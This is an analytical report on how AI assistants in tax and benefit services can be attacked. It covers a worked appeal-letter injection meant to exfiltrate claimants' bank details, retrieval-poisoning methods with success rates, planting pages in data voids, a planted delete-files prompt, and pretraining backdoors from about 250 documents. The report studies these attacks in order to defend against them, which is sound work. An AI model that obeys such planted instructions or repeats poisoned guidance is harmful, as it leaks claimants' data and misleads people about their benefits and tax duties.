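The IRS's privacy assessments give some idea of what its Salesforce systems contain. One, approved in June 2025, covers Phoenix, the Taxpayer Advocate's case system (IRS, 2025). Phoenix stores names, addresses, telephone numbers and Social Security numbers, and uses the Social Security numbers to look up taxpayers in other IRS systems. Another assessment from the same month covers the Chief Counsel's system, which holds between 100,000 and a million records on members of the public, is closed to the public, and takes in case information from court dockets (IRS, 2025). In both assessments the IRS answered "No" to the question about AI, but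 that was five months before the Agentforce news.

A third assessment, from February 2026, describes a portal for congressional staff through which an outsider's words can reach a tax case file (IRS, 2026). When someone with a tax problem asks their representative for help, an aide enters the request in the portal, and the software turns it into a case in Phoenix. The system gains about 250,000 records on members of the public each year. The aide logs in with House or Senate credentials, so the request arrives from a trusted source even if the constituent wrote most of it. According to the assessment, the portal does not use AI, but the published records do not show whether Agentforce reads the resulting cases.

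### A hypothetical appeal letter

Suppose a benefits office scans appeal letters into its case files. Caseworkers use an assistant that can search the files, summarise documents and send email. A fraudster sends a five-page appeal letter with a paragraph in the middle telling the assistant to find other claimants' bank details and include them in the acknowledgement. A caseworker then asks the assistant to summarise the appeal. The fraudster will receive bank details only if all of the following are true.

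1. The paragraph survives the office's intake. Very pale or tiny print may vanish when a machine scans a paper letter, whereas a PDF uploaded through a website usually keeps its text intact. Print dark enough to scan well is also dark enough for a clerk to notice.

2. The assistant reads that part of the letter. A request to summarise the whole appeal would take it in. A question about the date of the decision might bring up a different passage and leave the planted one in the file for another day.

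3. The model obeys. It has to treat the paragraph as an order, although it should be reading the letter as evidence. Appeal letters make this harder to judge because they contain honest requests, such as "please send a copy of the decision to my representative". The caseworker here wants only a summary, so the assistant should report such a request without acting on it.

4. The assistant can open other people's records. If the software confines it to the case on the screen (an instance of least privilege), the fraudster can steal only their own file.

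5. The data has a way out. Here that is email to an address the fraudster chose. If the assistant can only show text to the caseworker, with no images or live links, the bank details stay inside the office.

6. Nobody stops the message. A caseworker who reads the draft before it goes would probably notice a stranger's bank details in it. One with eighty acknowledgements to approve that afternoon might not.

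The third condition is the least predictable, and a fraudster can send more than one letter. Suppose 2% of attempts work, the highest rate Ye and colleagues recorded for plain commands on most models. If the attempts are independent and every other condition holds, fifty letters give about a 64% chance of at least one success. Rewording the paragraph after each failure could raise the odds, but the fraudster would need a way to find out which letters had failed.

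Attackers also face a deterrent, because an appeal carries a name and a claim number, and the planted paragraph stays on file as evidence. A careful attacker would use a stolen identity or put the text into a document that somebody else will submit, such as a landlord's letter or an employer's statement. The claimant who submits the document may not know the text is there.

A fraudster can also post a claimant a letter that looks as though it came from the tax office. The claimant photographs it and asks a general chatbot what it means. If the chatbot has access to the claimant's email, instructions in the letter could cause it to search the inbox. On America.gov, such a letter could expose at most what the user has typed or uploaded.

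### What there is to leak

GOV.UK Chat, a public information service, keeps users' questions for 12 months, and people who ask about benefits tend to explain their circumstances. The service checks messages for contact and card details, but this would not stop a message that identifies someone by their village, their rare illness and the month their husband died.

An injected instruction can reach that store only if a model reads the store. In Chat's published design, the model works from guidance and the current conversation, so one user's planted text should not bring out another user's questions. An attacker who wanted the whole store would have to break into the servers. This would change if staff used a second AI tool to study the logs, for example to find out what people ask about Universal Credit. That tool would be reading text written by outsiders, and an instruction typed in January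 could affect it when it read the logs in November. There is no sign that the Government Digital Service does this, but language models are very commonly used to summarise large numbers of user comments.

Case files are worth far more to a thief. Besides identity numbers, they may contain medical evidence, bank details, employers' names and the addresses of people who have moved to escape a violent partner. Unlike passwords, many of these facts cannot be changed after a leak. Agency staff are also using AI tools more. Help Net Security cites a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers in US states and territories, in which 82% reported that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year before. The figure covers all kinds of work and does not measure how many of those tools can open a case file.

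People who use a general chatbot or an AI email program are exposed mainly through connected accounts. In the Superhuman attack, the user asked only for a summary of recent mail, but the assistant sent out content from dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical. Someone who emails an accountant may have several years of tax returns in the same inbox. Shared files and calendars carry the same risk. In GeminiJack, which Help Net Security also describes, instructions in Google documents or calendar entries caused a company's AI search tool to send data to an outside server.

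### Confirmed breaches

These cases involve commercial software, and most are demonstrations by security researchers. None is a confirmed breach of a live tax or benefit assistant, and no such breach appears in the IRS assessments or the coverage of Agentforce's flaws.

OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes vulnerabilities that Capsule Security discovered, although its title suggests that data was stolen. In the theft of Mexican taxpayer records, the thief used an AI model to break into government systems rather than planting text for a tax agency's assistant to read.

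Planted instructions are in use outside the laboratory. Help Net Security reports that in July 2025 an update to Amazon's coding assistant Q went out with a prompt telling the assistant to delete files and cloud data, and that Amazon issued a patch two days later. Microsoft identified more than 50 different prompts that 31 companies in 14 industries had planted to tilt assistants' recommendations, and it lists finance among the subjects on which people could receive biased advice without knowing it. The strongest evidence of real-world use is therefore for sabotage and skewed advice, while the evidence for stolen personal data comes mostly from demonstrations.

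The lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, because a successful leak can leave little to notice. In Capsule's PipeLeak test, the employee who triggered the agent saw no indication that data had left. SiliconANGLE's *‘GrafanaGhost’ vulnerability allowed for silent data exfiltration through AI workflows* (2026) describes a flaw in Grafana, a program for monitoring data, that could have leaked private data with no visible sign of compromise. To find such a leak afterwards, an agency would need to keep and review a record of what its assistant read and of every image request and message that followed.

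## False documents in the assistant's own collection

In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants a false statement in the assistant's document collection, and someone who asks an ordinary question gets the wrong deadline, rate or limit. The attack needs no hidden instructions and leaks no data.

Researchers have studied this route into a RAG system more than any other. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 papers that are mainly about attacks. In 42 of them, the attacker plants content before the search takes place.

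### How the search chooses its passages

The embedding model *E* turns each passage *d* in the collection *D*, and each question *q*, into a vector, or list of numbers. The program then scores each passage by how closely its vector points in the same direction as the question's:

$$s(q,d)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by their lengths, so that only direction counts. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles. Some systems leave out the division.

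Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a question about savings has the vector (0.8, 0.6), a passage on savings rules has (0.6, 0.8), and a passage on fishing licences has (−0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so dividing by the lengths doesn't change the scores. The savings passage scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the fishing passage scores 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

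The program keeps the *k* highest-scoring passages, written *R*ₖ(*q*, *D*), and gives them to the language model along with the question. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes searching and then writing as the standard form of RAG. Many of the experiments below use *k* = 5.

The attacker enlarges the collection from *D* to *D*′ by adding a planted passage *p*:

$$D' = D \cup \{p\}$$

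The true passages, the embedding model and the language model all stay as they were. The attacker picks a question *q* and a false answer *a*\*, and succeeds if the model gives *a*\* when it works from the enlarged collection. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions for this. The search has to return the planted passage, and the model has to adopt the false answer once it has the passage in front of it. The chance of success is the product of the two:

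$$P(\text{success}) = P\big(p \in R_k(q,D')\big)\times P\big(\text{model answers } a^{*} \mid p \in R_k(q,D')\big)$$

To be retrieved, a planted passage only has to score higher than the genuine passage that would otherwise take the last of the *k* places. An attacker who knows nothing about the embedding model can raise the passage's score by starting it with the question itself, since few texts will match the question more closely. The question doesn't contain a false answer, so Zou and colleagues build each planted text from two parts, one to get it retrieved and the other to mislead the model.

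### From five planted documents to one

Zou and colleagues tested their attack, PoisonedRAG, on Natural Questions, a set of questions paired with 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. They planted five passages for each question they targeted, without access to the search program's settings or the language model. The model then gave the false answer to 97% of the targeted questions.

When the model reads only five passages, five planted ones can take every place and leave it with no true passage. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked at 50 of the same questions in a system nobody had attacked. For most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant. PoisonedRAG therefore succeeded partly because its planted passages outnumbered the true ones.

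The team then allowed each attack one planted passage per question. The version of PoisonedRAG that works without knowledge of the search program fell to between 0.52 and 0.69 on Natural Questions, depending on the model. One version of the team's own attack, CorruptRAG, reached 0.89 to 0.97. Every passage in that version repeats the question, describes the correct answer as outdated, and presents the false answer as confirmed by the latest data. A second version, which uses a language model to rewrite these passages as ordinary prose, scored 0.85 to 0.95.

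The search returned the single planted passage for 98% or 99% of the questions under both attacks, so nearly all the difference in their success comes from how often the model adopted the false answer once it had the passage. Dividing success by retrieval puts that rate at roughly 53% to 70% for a passage that only asserts the false answer, and 91% to 99% for one that also calls the true answer outdated. CorruptRAG's success stayed about the same when the model read 30 passages instead of five.

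Those models were GPT-3.5 and several versions of GPT-4, which are now old, and researchers have since changed how they count success. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) rebuilt PoisonedRAG with one planted passage, an older and smaller model (Llama 2), and a second model to judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim. PoisonedRAG's success rate was 48.2%, about half the original headline figure. Qian's attack edits a genuine passage so that it still reads naturally, then adds the false claim. The planted passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of Natural Questions queries, and 57.5% of all queries got the false answer. Assuming the model read those same ten passages, it adopted the claim about two-thirds of the time when the planted passage was among them.

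### What happened on newer models

The problem has persisted as language models have improved. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) ran five attacks against eight models, planting one passage of at most 100 words per question. In their own attack, also called DenialRAG, the passage names the correct answer, denies it, and explains how earlier sources supposedly made the mistake. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions for three of the attacks and six of the models. Each rate is based on 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

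| Model | False answer simply asserted (PoisonedRAG) | True answer called outdated (CorruptRAG, prose version) | True answer named and explained away (DenialRAG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 77% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 44% | 55% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 76% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49% | 60% | 60% |

GPT-5.5 was much more likely than GPT-4o to give the false answer when the passage called the true answer outdated. Against GPT-5.5, the same attack scored 91% on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one passage, and 69% on MS MARCO, whose questions come from web searches. DenialRAG, by contrast, did worse against GPT-5.5 than against GPT-4o on Natural Questions. An operator who tested a new model with only one style of false passage could easily misjudge how vulnerable it is.

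The figures probably overstate the harm somewhat, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared in the output, even if the model went on to reject it. The results also depend heavily on details of the set-up. The prose version of CorruptRAG scored 85% against GPT-4o in the 2025 experiment and 44% here, although both teams used the same search model and the same value of *k*. The prompt, the choice of questions and the wording of the planted text could each explain some of the gap.

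A further test by the same team helps explain why the "outdated" story works. When they removed the sentence that explains away the true answer, leaving only the false assertion, average success across four models fell by about 17 percentage points. Success also fell when the passage still sounded like a correction but did not name the true answer. A model may reject a bare falsehood because it conflicts with the true answer, which the model learned in training or found in another passage. Naming the true answer and explaining it away resolves that conflict.

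*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this further by turning the correction into a story. The planted passage acknowledges the accepted answer, invents events that overturned it, and lists authorities that supposedly agree with the new one. With one such passage per question, the attack succeeded 86% to 91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS MARCO.

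The highest of those figures come from an unusual collection in which almost half the passages were false. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only the 115 to 127 genuine passages linked to their 100 questions, then added 100 planted ones. The MS MARCO test is more informative because it had 9,139 genuine passages. The search returned a planted passage for at most 66% of questions in that test, so the model must have adopted the false answer in over 90% of those cases. PoisonedRAG's passages turned up more often, for 88% of questions, but the attack succeeded only 34% to 43% of the time. All four models tested were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), far fewer than leading commercial models have.

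Another 2026 attack, *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), splits a false claim across two planted passages. One attaches the false answer to something similar to the subject of the question, and the other states that the two share the same answer. Neither passage links the question to the false answer, but a model that reads both can infer the link. The team used full collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages and let the model read ten, so the planted passages made up at most a fifth of what it read. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the attack succeeded for 88% of queries from Natural Questions, 90% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS MARCO. In the same conditions, PoisonedRAG succeeded for 32% of queries from Natural Questions.

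With only the two linked facts, and without the specially chosen endings that the team added to each passage, success on Natural Questions fell to 42%. The endings imitate system notes that describe the text as reliable or instruct the model to connect the facts, which makes them similar to prompt injection. The attack also involves trial and error. Before planting anything, the attacker pastes the two passages into the target assistant with the question and checks the answer, up to 25 times per question. When the team used one general pair of endings for every question and allowed no further tries, success was 50% on Natural Questions and only 22% on MS MARCO. An attacker could run these tests on any public assistant, though a burst of near-identical messages about one benefit rule might attract attention.

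Larger models were more vulnerable to InceptionRAG, apparently because they are better at combining facts. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 46% of the time against a small Llama 2 model and 88% of the time against Gemini. The models differ in much more than size, so we can't tell the cause from this comparison.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports attack success rates of 46.7% for GPT-5.3, 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% for Llama 4. It used 15 scenarios per model, so the gap between GPT-5.3 and Claude is only two scenarios. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted ten documents per HotpotQA question. With a range of defences switched on, their attack averaged 61.8% against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5. The same attack averaged only 32% to 35% against small open models on Natural Questions.

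### A false savings limit for Universal Credit

None of these experiments used tax or benefit guidance, so an example has to bridge the gap. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age on low incomes. In the 2025–26 tax year, someone with more than £16,000 in savings could not normally get it, and savings between £6,000 and £16,000 reduced the payment. The £16,000 limit had not changed since the benefit began in 2013. (Anyone deciding whether to claim should check the current figure on GOV.UK.)

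Suppose an attacker gets a page into the collection falsely stating that the limit fell to £10,000 in April. A woman with £12,000 in the bank asks the assistant how much she can have in savings and still claim. The five best genuine passages score 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.83 and 0.80. The false one scores 0.87, so it ranks third and the passage that scored 0.80 drops out. The model now has four passages that give the limit as £16,000 and one that gives it as £10,000.

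The false passage is outnumbered four to one, so a majority count would reject it. But it also claims that £16,000 was the limit until April. Read that way, the five passages are consistent, with four describing the old rule and one describing the new. The four true passages even support the false one by confirming its account of the past. As a result, the woman gets the answer that she has too much money to claim.

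This reasoning would be correct if the limit really had changed. British benefit rates usually change every April, and tax thresholds and allowances often change with the new tax year. After a change, one page may have the new figure for a time while several others still have the old one. An assistant that trusts the majority would then give last year's figure, while one that trusts the newest page would give the right one. Operators therefore want the assistant to trust the newest page, and an attacker can exploit that. A notice that a figure has changed is also routine in tax guidance, unlike a sudden correction to a film's cast list in an encyclopedia.

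Adding more true passages is only a partial defense. In a CorruptRAG experiment that gave the model extra correct material, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.14, but CorruptRAG's fell only from 0.97 to 0.80. Government websites tend to repeat important rules across many pages. This repetition should protect well against a stray false figure, but it protects much less against one presented as an update.

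The savings limit is one of the harder targets for false documents. It has stayed at £16,000 for so long that the figure will have appeared many times in a model's training data, and the model may still give it when a false document contradicts it. The benefit's monthly rate may be more vulnerable, because last April's figure may be too recent for the model to have learned. Jung and colleagues compared a model's accuracy with and without search. On HotpotQA, it answered 37% of questions correctly without documents and 49% with them. On NeoQA, a set of questions about invented events, its accuracy was 3% without documents and 29% with them. A question about this year's rates is more like NeoQA, since the model depends almost entirely on what the search returns. Most poisoning experiments use older general-knowledge questions, so they could understate the danger for newly changed rates.

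The InceptionRAG method would also work well against benefits guidance, because official pages often explain one scheme by referring to another with the same rules. An attacker could put a false limit on a page about a little-known local scheme, and say elsewhere that the scheme uses the same limit as Universal Credit. An official who checked every page for a wrong Universal Credit figure would not find one.

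The share of people who would get the wrong answer depends on both parts of the formula. Suppose the search returns the false passage for 60% of the ways people phrase the question, and the model adopts it in 75% of those cases. Then 45% of those who ask get the false limit (0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45). These percentages are invented, since nobody has published measurements for a benefits assistant.

### Ways into an official collection

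All the experiments start with the planted document already in the collection. Zou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get it there by editing Wikipedia, publishing on a website that the system collects from, or having an insider add the text. They cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. There are fewer ways to plant a document in an official collection, and they differ from these.

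The most direct route is a stolen publishing account. Because GOV.UK Chat picks up published changes so quickly, someone who tricked an official into giving up a password could affect both the website and the assistant with a single edit. They could also do more than the experiments allow. In ToxicRAG, for instance, the attacker can only add documents, not change or delete genuine ones. A person with a publishing account could edit the main page on savings and so replace a true passage in the collection with a false one. The altered page would keep its address and document type, so GOV.UK Chat's re-ranking would favour it just as before.

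Such an edit would also be visible to everyone who reads the page, including the officials responsible for it and the charities that advise claimants, so the false figure might last only hours. Publishing systems normally record who made a change. A careful attacker would choose a page that few people read but that the search still returns for some common question.

False documents can also enter through hijacked web addresses. Government bodies set up websites for campaigns and consultations, host them with outside companies, then let the contracts lapse. If the official address still points to the old host, a stranger may be able to claim the space there and publish under a government name. The ForcedLeak researchers exploited similar neglect when they bought an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted. GOV.UK Chat takes its content from one publishing system, so an abandoned site elsewhere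 should not affect it. America.gov draws on so many websites that its operators can hardly know the condition of each one.

In June 2023 TechCrunch reported that scammers had uploaded PDF advertisements for hacking services to the official websites of several US state and county governments. Spammers target government sites because search engines rank them highly. Some of these sites have upload forms or outdated software that let strangers store files, and someone could use the same weakness to store a false document about tax refunds. The advertisements were not aimed at chatbots, and an assistant would find such a document only if its search covers uploaded files. It is not publicly known whether America.gov's search does.

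Some collections take in outside text by design. A tax office might add its public help forum because it contains thousands of real questions with answers. Unless the program separates staff replies from public ones, anyone with a forum account can add text that the assistant may treat as guidance. An agency might also import guidance from a contractor, a charity or a local authority, and its collection would be only as secure as that organisation's website. Internal tools such as HM Treasury's HERMeS have a similar problem, since anyone who can save a file in the staff folder it monitors can add to its collection.

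These routes are possible, but published research contains no confirmed case of anyone using one to plant false guidance in a live tax or benefit assistant.

### How far the experiments apply to a closed collection

For an official service, the formula needs one more term at the front:

$$P(\text{wrong advice}) = P(\text{entry})\times P(\text{retrieval})\times P(\text{adoption})$$

The experiments set the chance that a false document enters the collection at 1. That is reasonable for a wiki that anyone can edit, where a false sentence may remain for a while before somebody removes it. For GOV.UK the chance is much smaller, and nobody outside the government has the information to estimate it. A 90% success rate in the experiments therefore does not mean that GOV.UK Chat has a 90% chance of giving false advice.

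The retrieval results apply only in part. *Confundo* (2026) notes that working RAG systems split documents into pieces before storing them, whereas many experiments use documents too short to be split. Splitting can break an attack by separating the text meant to get the document retrieved from the false claim, so the search may return the first without the second. GOV.UK Chat splits its pages at headings, so this could happen to a long planted page with several headings. A single 100-word paragraph, like those Zhurekbay and colleagues used, would probably stay whole.

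A larger collection provides only modestly more protection. Qian's planted passages reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions in a collection of 361,000 passages, and for 74.2% in a sampled test based on 21 million. GOV.UK Chat, with roughly 700,000 passages, is much closer in size to the smaller collection. Its re-ranking step, which these experiments did not include, should lower the rank of a planted file of an unusual type, but it would not protect against a false sentence on a genuine guidance page.

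An attacker can't know exactly how each person will phrase a question, but this is a small obstacle. InceptionRAG planted passages written for one wording of each question, then searched with five rewritten versions. The search still returned both planted passages 99.9% of the time on average. Questions to a benefits assistant also cluster around a few subjects, so an attacker could guess the popular ones.

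The model's adoption of false passages is the result most likely to carry over to an official service. The model receives a passage as text and cannot detect how it entered the collection. It might even adopt a false passage more readily in an official service, because its instructions tell it to answer only from GOV.UK guidance and the passage arrives in a wrapper that describes it as a GOV.UK page. The experiments did not test this, so it remains a plausible guess. If adoption does carry over, closing the collection makes an attack much harder to start but leaves the model just as likely to repeat a false passage that gets through.

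Human editors are the main difference between an official site and an open wiki, but how much they would catch depends on the writing. The documents in CamoDocs contain words that a program chose to confuse defensive software, and their sentences are partly nonsense, so any editor would notice them. Fluent text is harder to catch. In a small study of 150 judgements, which Qian describes as preliminary, reviewers rated 78% of his passages as likely to survive a review, against 12% for an older attack that produces garbled text. Those reviewers worked in a simplified setting and were not specialists in benefit law. An official who knows the savings rules would notice a false limit at once, but the page might go instead to someone who checks only style and layout.

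An agency could replace much of this guesswork with a direct test. It could copy its collection to a separate system, add false passages about rates and limits, ask the public's most common questions, and count how many answers contain the false figures. The Government Digital Service has published accounts of its jailbreak testing, but no results from a test of this kind.

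## False guidance on the open web and in training data

An attacker who can't get a document into an official collection can still publish it on the open web, which general chatbots search. *UK tax authority plans digital ambassadors to counter AI misinformation* (Rees, Bloomberg, October 2026) cites a survey in which about three in ten Britons had turned to such tools for financial advice. A chatbot may find a false page in a web search and use it in an answer, or a company may include the page in the training data for a later model.

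### A wrong VAT deadline

An example of the first route comes from value-added tax (VAT). A British business normally has to file its VAT return within one calendar month and seven days of the end of the accounting period. In May 2026, *Issue 143 of Agent Update*, a bulletin for tax advisers from HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), warned that external websites and search summaries were wrongly saying that a business could file on the next working day if the deadline fell on a weekend.

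ICAEW's *What is the deadline for submitting a VAT return?* (2026), from the chartered accountants' professional body, gives Sunday 7 June as the deadline for the period that ended on 30 April 2026. A business that trusted the false rule and filed on Monday 8 June would have been late and risked a penalty. LITRG's *Clarifying VAT return deadlines* (2026), from a group that campaigns on tax for people on low incomes, advises a business that cannot file at the weekend to file by the last working day before the deadline, whereas the false rule moves the date later.

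The evidence that AI played a part is reasonable but incomplete. HMRC had noticed more late returns when the deadline fell on a weekend or bank holiday. In May, ICAEW wrote only that AI software could be a contributing factor. Rees reports that by October HMRC had traced the error to one website. Other sites had copied the page, people had spread the claim on social media, and AI tools had then picked it up. None of these accounts gives the number of late returns or separates businesses that asked a chatbot from those that read one of the websites.

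Nothing in them suggests that anyone planted the error. But an attacker could deliberately spread an error the same way, and the copying would help, because five copies of one mistake look like five sources that agree, both to a reader and to a model that compares pages.

### Pages planted for a search to find

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested live chatbots against deliberately planted web pages. The attack uses a data void, a search topic on which little or nothing reliable exists online. The attacker picks or invents such a topic, publishes a page about it, and gets people to look it up, for example by mentioning it on a forum. The chatbot searches, finds little except the attacker's page, and writes an answer from it.

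The team invented 56 harmless false claims in business, health, law, politics and technology, and published one page for each. One claim was that small aircraft are always red, which the page tied to the 2026 Singapore Airshow. The team then asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro short questions about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. They counted an answer as a success if it used the page's content or linked to it.

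The planted page appeared in 31% of answers, but its success depended heavily on where it was. The team put 20 pages on a web domain more than six years old and 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google by hand. They left the other 15 on new sites for search engines to find. The first two groups together had a success rate of 42.3%. If the team tested every page equally often, those 41 pages account for the entire 31% (0.423 × 41/56 = 0.31), so the other 15 almost never appeared in answers. An attacker needs to get a page indexed, but that takes only a free website and Google's submission form.

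Chatbots attached a warning to 26.8% of the planted content they used or cited. In about 22% of all answers, they repeated the attacker's content with no warning. Asking in a sceptical tone helped slightly at most, and the choice of chatbot made no large difference, although the sample was too small to rule out modest effects.

Before their main test, Guerra and colleagues used 282 questions from an existing benchmark to see which page features were associated with ChatGPT retrieving and citing a page. Pages that used technical terms accurately had 2.26 times the odds of retrieval, and pages with statistics near the top had 2.11 times the odds. Pages with sections that explained things in simple terms had roughly half the odds of citation. The questions were deliberately obscure, so these associations may not hold for tax. If they do, a technical-looking page full of figures could have an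 advantage over official guidance in plain English.

The 31% figure does not apply to ordinary tax questions. The team deliberately chose topics with almost no other coverage, whereas thousands of pages explain how to register for tax. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) avoids this difficulty by assuming that the search engine returns at least one of the attacker's pages for every targeted query. It therefore tests what a model does with a false page, not whether the search finds one.

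Tax and benefits do have voids, though. A scammer could send letters about a refund scheme that doesn't exist, and the only page about the scheme would be the scammer's own. In the hours after a Budget speech, people search for changes that officials have not yet explained. Old names leave gaps too, because people still search for "tax credits" after Universal Credit has replaced them and fewer organisations write about them. Guerra and colleagues also cite research on American church groups whose members were told to look up a coming tax bill themselves instead of trusting news coverage. Well-covered subjects can also have voids. Many pages give the VAT deadline, but perhaps far fewer explain what happens when it falls on a Sunday.

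### Fraud, marketing and mistakes

Scammers have already made money by planting false content on the web. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, records that scammers got fake customer-service numbers into answers from Google's and OpenAI's systems, and that people who trusted them lost money. Gizmodo describes a report by Aurascape, a security company, on how scammers plant their own phone numbers so that Perplexity and Google's AI summaries present them as official contact details.

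The same method would work well with tax helplines, because people ring them when they are worried about a bill and expect to give their name, address and tax reference. GOV.UK Chat should be much harder to exploit this way, since it searches only GOV.UK pages. A general chatbot may find the correct number and a false one in the same search.

Marketing is a less clear case. Companies write pages and forum posts to get chatbots to recommend them, and much of this is ordinary advertising. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites a June 2026 report by the news site 404 Media about companies that use Reddit to manipulate ChatGPT and Google's AI search. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) cites coverage of a fake fitness tracker that fooled chatbots in China. A tax-refund company that posts invented customer praise is closer to the fake tracker case than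 to ordinary advertising, even if every tax rule on its website is correct.

A chatbot's answer looks the same whether the page behind it was a fraud, an advertisement or a mistake. To tell them apart, an investigator has to find the original page and ask who gains from it. A false phone number can be traced to whoever answers it. A false VAT deadline has no obvious beneficiary, which is one reason to think it began as an honest error. The distinction also affects the remedy, because the owner of a mistaken page will often correct it when asked, while a fraudster will put up another page.

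### The tax authority's response

HMRC is responding to false guidance by publishing more, in more places. Rees reports that it plans to send officials onto forums such as Reddit as "digital ambassadors", who will point users to the correct advice. It has set up an alert system, "HMRC Verified", to counter false claims online and steer language models towards the right information. Staff have guidance on making official pages "LLM ready", or easier for models to use. HMRC is also considering a tool that would find tax claims online, compare them with official advice and draft a reply for a human to approve.

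This makes sense as a way to fill data voids, because if the only page on a question is wrong, an official page on that question gives the chatbot something better to find. HMRC says that language models now highlight the correct information as a result of its changes. That is plausible, since a chatbot that searches the web can change its answer as soon as the search results change, but Rees gives no before-and-after figures. The approach also works best on errors that last long enough for officials to notice them, as the VAT error did. A scammer's phone number may deceive people within a few days, before officials notice it.

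The plan has its own risks. Anyone can open a forum account and claim to work for HMRC, so readers will need a reliable way to recognise the real ambassadors. The proposed checking tool would read text that strangers wrote, which exposes it to indirect injection. The human who approves each reply would be an important protection against this.

HMRC set out its expectations for software developers earlier, in January 2026, in *Guidelines for using generative artificial intelligence if you’re a software developer*, which covers commercial products that help people submit tax information. HMRC expects developers to draw on official publications, legislation and established case law, let users see which sources the software used, and update those sources when the law changes. The software should also prompt users to check results where needed and tell them when a question calls for a professional.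 In a later document on software standards, HMRC repeats these expectations and plans stronger standards that build on its existing requirements.

Good sources would have prevented the VAT error in tax software. But the guidelines do not cover general chatbots that only answer questions, and a business that files through reliable software could still get the wrong deadline from a chatbot.

### Backdoors from about 250 documents

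The same false page can also end up in a model's training data. An attacker can plant text in either of the two main stages of training. In pretraining, a company adjusts the model's parameters so that it better predicts each next token in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, the company trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers or dangerous requests with refusals.

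Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text.

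The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each began with a piece of a normal document, followed by a trigger string and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack did not work with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

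A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The poisoned share was therefore

$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{20\times 13\times 10^{9}}\approx 0.00016\%$$

An earlier study assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the training data. For the same model, that would mean writing about 155,000 documents of this length instead of 250. Access to the data is not an obvious obstacle either. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that malicious edits to Wikipedia alone could affect about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset.

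This does not prove that 250 web pages can make a chatbot give false tax advice. The backdoor produced nonsense, which a user would notice at once. The team did not test whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Leading commercial models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for them.

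The number of poisoned pages an attacker needs also depends on the trigger. An unusual string has no other meaning in the training data, so no honest documents counteract the poisoned ones. A phrase like "Universal Credit" appears in a great many honest documents, which train the model to treat it normally, so an attacker would probably need far more than 250 pages to use it as a trigger.

### False facts without a trigger

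The VAT error needs no trigger. If enough copies of the page enter the training data, a later model may wrongly learn that a weekend deadline moves to Monday.

The closest test of false advice comes from medicine, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025). According to Tian and Rizoiu's *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), the study compared poisoned models with matched models trained on unpoisoned data, and blinded clinical reviewers judged whether passages the models wrote could cause harm. Harmful medical advice is closer than gibberish to the danger taxpayers face, because it can read like good advice. Unlike tax rules, though, most medical facts do not change every April.

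Tian and Rizoiu then studied how a false fact affects a model that has learned it. They trained eight open models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false fact, and trained matched models on the true versions. In the first test, a direct one, the poisoned models favoured the false capital over the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time.

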